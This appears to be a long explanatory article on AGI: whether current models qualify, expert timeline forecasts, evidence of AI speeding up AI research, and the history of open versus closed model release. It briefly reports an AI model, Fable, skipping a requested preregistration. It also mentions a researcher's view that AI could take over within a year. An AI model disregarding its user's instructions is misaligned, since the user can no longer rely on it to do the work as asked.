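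Models also make mistakes that people would not. Walsh confidently predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Chen and colleagues reply that people also assert false memories with confidence. One participant in the Daily Nous discussion answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Unpredictable errors are harder for an employer to plan around.

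Joscha Bach objects that models need far too much data, and too much computing power to answer even the simplest question. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would read about 3 billion words. Models train on trillions, on the order of a thousand lifetimes of reading. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess skill, but if intelligence is the ability to learn, as Chollet holds, the faster learner is more intelligent. Some people also learn slowly, but even they need far less text than models do.

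Ben Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. The usual reply, which is strong here, is that most people never produce an important original idea, and nobody denies that they have general intelligence. Goertzel's remark could even support the view that Astra has general intelligence if Astra could do everything he can. But he said only that he can do whatever Astra does, which would also be true if Astra could do much less than he can.

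### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded in November 2026 that it was "almost" AGI. On his blog, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He calls Fable "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that this unevenness has become harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts.

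Some of his trials went almost perfectly. He asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for doing so. Fable read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Fable's results in research were more mixed. It chose a question about the fees for registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But Fable did not register its plan publicly in advance, although he had asked it to. The paper also ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never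 cut anything.

Fable had similar trouble when he asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

Many professors have designed a dull course or written an overlong paper, and Mollick wonders whether his instructions were partly at fault. It is therefore fair to reply that people have the same failings when the question is intelligence, but that reply is less helpful for deciding whether a system can work alone, which the charter requires. Mollick also asked Fable to run a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It read public agendas from 201 local governments, produced a plausible plan, and estimated a 20% to 40% chance of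 success. He stopped the experiment before Fable dealt with any customers, partly because he feared it would sell them something poor.

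## How experts are divided on near-term AGI

Researchers who agree that AGI has not arrived can differ by most of a century about when it will. In November 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. The forecasts differ partly because different people were asked different questions, and partly because researchers disagree about how AI will develop.

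### Who answered, and about what

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). The news site Cybernews ran an online poll of 103 authors of AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The AI Futures Project's latest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*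 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047), if AGI arrives before 2100 |
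| Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
| Cybernews: 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |
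| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Several of these forecasts are compatible. A system might do all the work of an AI company's researchers and still be unable to build a model car, so AI could reach the AI Futures Project's milestone in 2027 and Metaculus's in 2032. Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone that requires playing an old video game instead of building a model car, to arrive in August 2028.

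The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is strict because of the word "every". A system that beat the top tenth of lawyers, programmers and accountants would still not qualify as AGI if it was mediocre at film editing. If AI's abilities remain as uneven as they are now, the date it meets this definition will depend on the skill it learns last. Cybernews asked only about "a wide range" of tasks, which helps to explain why a fifth of its respondents thought AGI already existed.

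Different definitions of AGI do not fully explain why experts disagree about when it will come. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey included two questions about full human-level ability, one about "high-level machine intelligence" and the other about "full automation of labour".

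| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be possible | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2024 survey | 2042 | 2098 |

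In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for an even chance that machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the gap can't be explained by Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation of labour comes later because businesses must also adopt the machines.

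Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to justify the gap, so it seems unlikely that most respondents had a settled view of either date.

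According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the changes between surveys are more informative than the dates because the questions have stayed nearly identical. The forecast date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for every occupation moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. However respondents interpreted the questions, they came to expect these milestones sooner, with the largest shift after the release of ChatGPT.

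Comparisons with other surveys are riskier even when the terms match. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a survey that also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, online copy 2025). Their respondents gave even odds of it by 2040–2050, earlier than AI Impacts' respondents did in 2016. But Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than AI Impacts used.

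### Conditions, question forms and who replies

AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. A person might say the chance will reach 50% in 20 years, but give only 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years. Fixing the years tends to produce later forecasts than fixing the probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even under a single definition. The published date combines answers to both forms of the question, so it depends partly on how many people received each.

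A forecast can sound earlier than it is if it assumes that AGI will arrive by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will reach this agreement. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Their chance would reach 50% only in the later year for which their conditional chance was 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

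The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may not hold, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared the groups they could identify and found that most replied at similar rates, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably also reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found names. These researchers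 have seen the newest models, though many also own shares in the companies. The AI Futures Project has the opposite problem, because people who expect AGI in 2060 seldom join a group that forecasts it for 2027.

AI Impacts' latest survey results were already more than 18 months old when they were published. Respondents had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. Their forecast of 2042 reflects opinion in late 2024, and it would be wrong to cite it as researchers' response to the events of 2026.

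### What prominent researchers and executives expect

Laboratory leaders mostly give earlier dates than survey respondents. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" might be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. That same month, Demis Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. Since 2009, his colleague Shane Legg has given even odds of a minimal form of AGI by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

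These people know about models that outsiders have not seen. They also raise money on the prospect of AGI, so their dates are evidence of what the companies are preparing for but not an independent check on the surveys.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Many people in Silicon Valley took this as scepticism, and he said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at parties in San Francisco. Yet a decade from 2025 is 2035, seven years before the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. Yann LeCun said in September 2026 that large language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence, a view that still allows for another method to reach it fairly soon. Gary Marcus also doubts that approach, and has bet that AI will fall short of broad human ability by the end of 2027. He dismissed *AI 2027*, the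 AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of AI that automates its own research, as fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

### Whether current methods can learn continually

Karpathy expected a long wait mainly because models do not keep learning after training. If giving them notes and longer inputs can make up for this, companies may only need to improve their existing systems. Otherwise, someone will have to invent a new way for models to learn, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

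Most researchers surveyed on the question doubt that present methods are enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because AAAI asked before the models of 2026 and some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean only larger models and more text. Much of companies' progress since then has come from further training on problems with checkable answers, and respondents might disagree on whether that counts as a current approach.

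The Cybernews poll is more recent but much smaller. In it, 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that present methods were enough, and 26.2% that they might be. But 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. Some of them may have been careless, but a person can consistently expect a breakthrough soon, particularly if AI systems help with the research.

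### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could accelerate until years of advances take months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this is possible given the preliminary evidence, and that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

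Faster research alone does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because each improvement may need more work than the last. Suppose that one improvement takes a company 12 months. Each improved model makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, but each new improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last because the company has already used the easy ideas. The next two improvements take 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 / 1.5) and 7.7 months, so progress accelerates. If each improvement instead needs 1.8 times as much work as the last, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more.

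The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that on METR's index, which combines a model's scores on many tests, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

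METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast.

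That is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Suppose researchers spend half a project working and half waiting for experiments to finish on the company's computers. If AI lets them work 12 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, so overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing and people's poor judgement of such effects.

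Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses in METR's report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is serious, but outsiders cannot check the 80% figure without that evidence.

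The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. The three newer internal models make that interpretation hard to defend.

The acceleration is therefore probable, at least on measurable tasks, but whether it will continue is much less certain. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, they got July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Using employees' own reports of their productivity, they got mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they restricted it to simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of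 1.7 by November 2026. It gave a later date when those histories also had to match slower progress in May.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The restricted model is the least reliable. Even under its most aggressive settings, it had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Keeping only the few simulated histories that contain the speed-up means relying on a model that has just failed, and Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why it failed.

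In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

### Whether compute and data hold out

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a training run five years later would use 1,024 times as much. Better chips can supply some of that increase, but companies would have to pay for the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Sarma and colleagues assume that investment will continue, but say that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public hostility or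 regulation could stop it.

The supply of text is also finite. Other researchers at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Models can now learn a great deal with little new text by attempting mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. It is less clear how well this works for tasks such as writing a good novel or managing a department, where results are harder to check.

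METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Twelve months is also too short a period to settle whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s. Anyone who expects that has to believe either that funding will continue for years or that AI will find ways to make progress with less money.

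### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI researchers have often been too optimistic about timing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote just over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Amodei was right about the direction, but his prediction was too early even for Anthropic.

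Forecasters have also made large errors by underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studies automated research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

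The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions within two years. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but his median was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged into the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. In December 2025 the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, told reporters that many people had pushed their forecasts later after seeing how uneven AI's performance was.

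The shift to later forecasts lasted about three months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete now seemed to double every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an automated coder must do reliably, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brought the date forward by about six months.

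In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They shortened their forecasts only slightly that month. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but his moved three years in three months, mostly because of one report, and could easily move again.

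None of these cases shows who is good at forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Forecasters can build a track record by predicting mathematics contest results and test scores, but they can only hope that it carries over to AGI.

### Reading a median with a wide spread

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, which means they considered it about as likely to arrive before then as after. They also gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. A government that considered only the median might put off preparing for twenty years, although few governments would ignore a 10% chance of war within four years.

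The median may also match nobody's opinion. Grace and colleagues obtained the 2047 date by fitting a curve of rising probability to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Suppose that five researchers give AGI by 2030 a 90% chance and five others give it 10%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2030, although every member has a firm view and half of them think AGI by then is very unlikely. Readers who use such a figure need to know whether the researchers are all unsure or divided into camps, because new evidence about continual learning could settle a dispute between camps but might leave researchers who are simply unsure no more certain.

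Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible dates and agreeing in advance which events would change the plan. One of their examples is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But that figure covers one company, which used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work Claude leads. A government would have to decide what counts as automated and who measures it before it could use the 50% trigger.

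## What it means to develop AGI openly

Besides its papers, training code and weights, an AGI project could publish its data and test results. It could also give outsiders a say in decisions such as what to build and when to stop.

### What a project can open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system that a developer can release into three groups. The first is the model, including its weights and the ability to query or adapt it. The second helps outsiders judge the model's risks, for example through test results and information about the training data. The third helps them rebuild the model, through a technical paper, the training code and the training settings. The groups overlap, because rebuilding a model exactly also requires its original training data.

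Researchers with access to a model's training data can answer some questions that they couldn't answer from its weights alone. If a model solves a difficult puzzle, for example, they can search the training text for that puzzle. Without the text, they may be unable to tell whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it, a distinction that is central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

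None of the three groups includes control over the project, so a developer could publish everything it makes and still decide alone what to make next.

### Degrees of access

Solaiman arranges access to AI systems in six levels. The examples show how developers first released each system, between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
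| Staged | More of the system at each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat program where they can enter requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the research community BigScience |

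The levels do not form a perfect scale. Staged release is a timetable that can move a model from one level to another, as it did with GPT-2, which ended up downloadable. A developer can also restrict access at several levels, such as by giving the weights only to approved researchers. Such restrictions work better for a hosted service than for weights that people can copy. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

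In the period Solaiman studied, language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly more open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. Size is no longer a good guide to how open a model is. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 has 117 billion weights, and anyone can download it.

### What counts as open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a much stricter definition of open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough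 information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer does not have to release data that it cannot legally share. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could meet the definition by thoroughly describing the records and how it selected and processed them. Outsiders would then need comparable records of their own to rebuild the model. This compromise allows open-source AI in fields such as medicine, but it weakens the promise that anyone can check how a model was built.

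Even so, few well-known models qualify. The Decoder reports that Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition. Llama's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which conflicts with the first freedom.

A licence that forbids weapons research is also incompatible with that freedom. Such a ban would do little to stop terrorists, who would ignore it anyway, but it might influence a company with a reputation and assets to lose.

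### Four models compared

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training text and code of its OLMo language models, along with versions saved partway through training. Few developers of large models release all of these.

| Model | Level of access | What an outsider can do | What an outsider cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Fully open | Search the training text, watch abilities develop during training, retrain the model with changes | Retrain it without a great deal of computing |
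| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Downloadable | Run it on a single 80 GB graphics processor, fine-tune it, read its reasoning | Search its training text or rebuild it |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Downloadable | Run and fine-tune it, follow a published account of the training method | Repeat the training exactly |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Hosted and API | Put questions to it, build products on it | Inspect it, or keep it after OpenAI withdraws it |

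OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) discloses little about gpt-oss's training data except that it was mostly English text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence and explained its method in a paper, but did not release the training data and code. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct them. OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4, and it removed the model from ChatGPT in 2025.

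To find out whether training on a particular kind of text makes a model deceptive, a safety researcher needs a model as open as OLMo. The gpt-oss release is open enough for a hospital with private records, or for someone who wants to remove a model's refusals.

### Open development and open release

OpenAI built gpt-oss in private and published the weights when it had finished, so outsiders could examine the model but could not influence its training. By contrast, more than 1,000 researchers took part in developing BLOOM. They worked in over 30 groups on matters ranging from the choice of data to the carbon footprint, and they could object to a decision before it shaped the model.

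The difference between developing a system openly and publishing it only at the end would matter more for AGI than it did for BLOOM. If a system became dangerous during training or while its developer was using it internally, publication at the end would come too late to warn anyone. Open development could warn people in time, but it would also show competitors how to build the system before anyone knew whether it was safe. A project can take a middle course by publishing its plans and test results as it goes while keeping the weights private.

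People can take part in a project without controlling it. The researchers who built the language model BLOOM trained it on a French public supercomputer, so they depended on whoever granted them the computer time.

### OpenAI's founding promise

The founders of OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AI, but they were less definite about publishing it. Their announcement of 11 December 2015, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording allowed the founders to withhold anything they considered dangerous. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads "as possible", without "safely".

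The announcement strongly encouraged researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. It did not promise to release a human-level system or the weights of any system.

The founders had privately treated openness as a matter of judgement even earlier. In June 2015, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman's plan would have shared AI's benefits widely while leaving control to very few people. A foundation would have owned the technology, and five people would have decided how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

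Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a competitor then and now, thought the public message was dangerous. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk, and he recommended a blog post that explained why. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took seriously the post's argument about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If that can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed,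 and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) later quoted this email to show that Musk had known its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI, and the email is good evidence of that. But the quoted passage stops just before the remark about recruitment. That remark suggests that the founders used openness to attract researchers while expecting to abandon it. Musk's private understanding is also weak evidence of what those researchers, or the public, had reason to expect.

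OpenAI also had a financial reason to become less open. By its own account, it realised in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than it thought a nonprofit could raise. Investors who put in that much money want the company to have something to sell, and a company cannot easily charge for a model that its competitors can download.

### GPT-2 and the case for caution

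In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write a page of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss what should follow.

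OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a scale of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. But each stage may add only a little risk while the stages together add a lot, so a developer who judges each release only against the previous one could end up approving any level of total risk.

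OpenAI had also found no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. That was reassuring about the smaller versions, but the public did not yet have the largest, so OpenAI could not tell from this how people would use it. Another group of partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, which showed that misuse was possible.

Critics at the time thought the worry about GPT-2 was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later came close to agreeing with them. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. If AGI did arrive that way, the only way to prepare would be to practise on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

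Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, rejected this account. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage said none of the caution depended on AGI arriving suddenly, and that releasing the model in steps and learning from each was exactly what OpenAI now recommends. He feared that the new version of events would require people to prove imminent danger before a company held anything back.

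The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned spam and fake news, which have nothing to do with how fast AGI arrives. Jack Clark, then its policy director, did tell MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research before it built AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one. But such examples would be useful whether AGI arrived suddenly or gradually.

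### From GPT-4 to gpt-oss

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was withholding the technical details as well as the weights. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes an interview in which Sutskever defended this. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, and he predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In a 2016 email, he had foreseen OpenAI becoming less open for safety reasons, but in the interview he conceded that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

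In a talk the following month, published as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepted that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating among the people who build it, but still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source very powerful future models.

In early 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" in not releasing more, according to VentureBeat. That August, the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested the larger model by fine-tuning it for harmful uses and judged the risk acceptable. That model roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, on the main reasoning tests. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, but did not release its weights.

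### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit he had funded with $38 million into a business. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

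The cut-off dates for Musk's claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk announced an appeal.

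A victory for Musk would not necessarily have made OpenAI more open either. He asked for damages payable to the nonprofit, the removal of OpenAI's leaders and the reversal of its restructuring, but a nonprofit can also keep its model weights secret.

### Meta's change of position

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became the best-known corporate defender of open models. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he compared Meta's Llama models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial rivals on most servers. He wanted developers to be able to adapt models without depending on one supplier. He also had business reasons. Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want another company to control AI in the same way. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue.

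His support always had a limit. He had said in an interview that April that Meta would stop publishing if its models changed in a way that made publication irresponsible. In July 2025, in a statement about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was therefore a change of emphasis, and it left Meta free to publish some models and withhold others. The business argument would also lose much of its force if Meta began to charge for its models.

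### Goertzel's Hyperon and SingularityNET

At both OpenAI and Meta, a few executives could decide how much to publish and later reverse the decision. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, wants to build it in a way that leaves nobody with that power. His project combines an AGI design called OpenCog Hyperon with a network called SingularityNET on which it could run.

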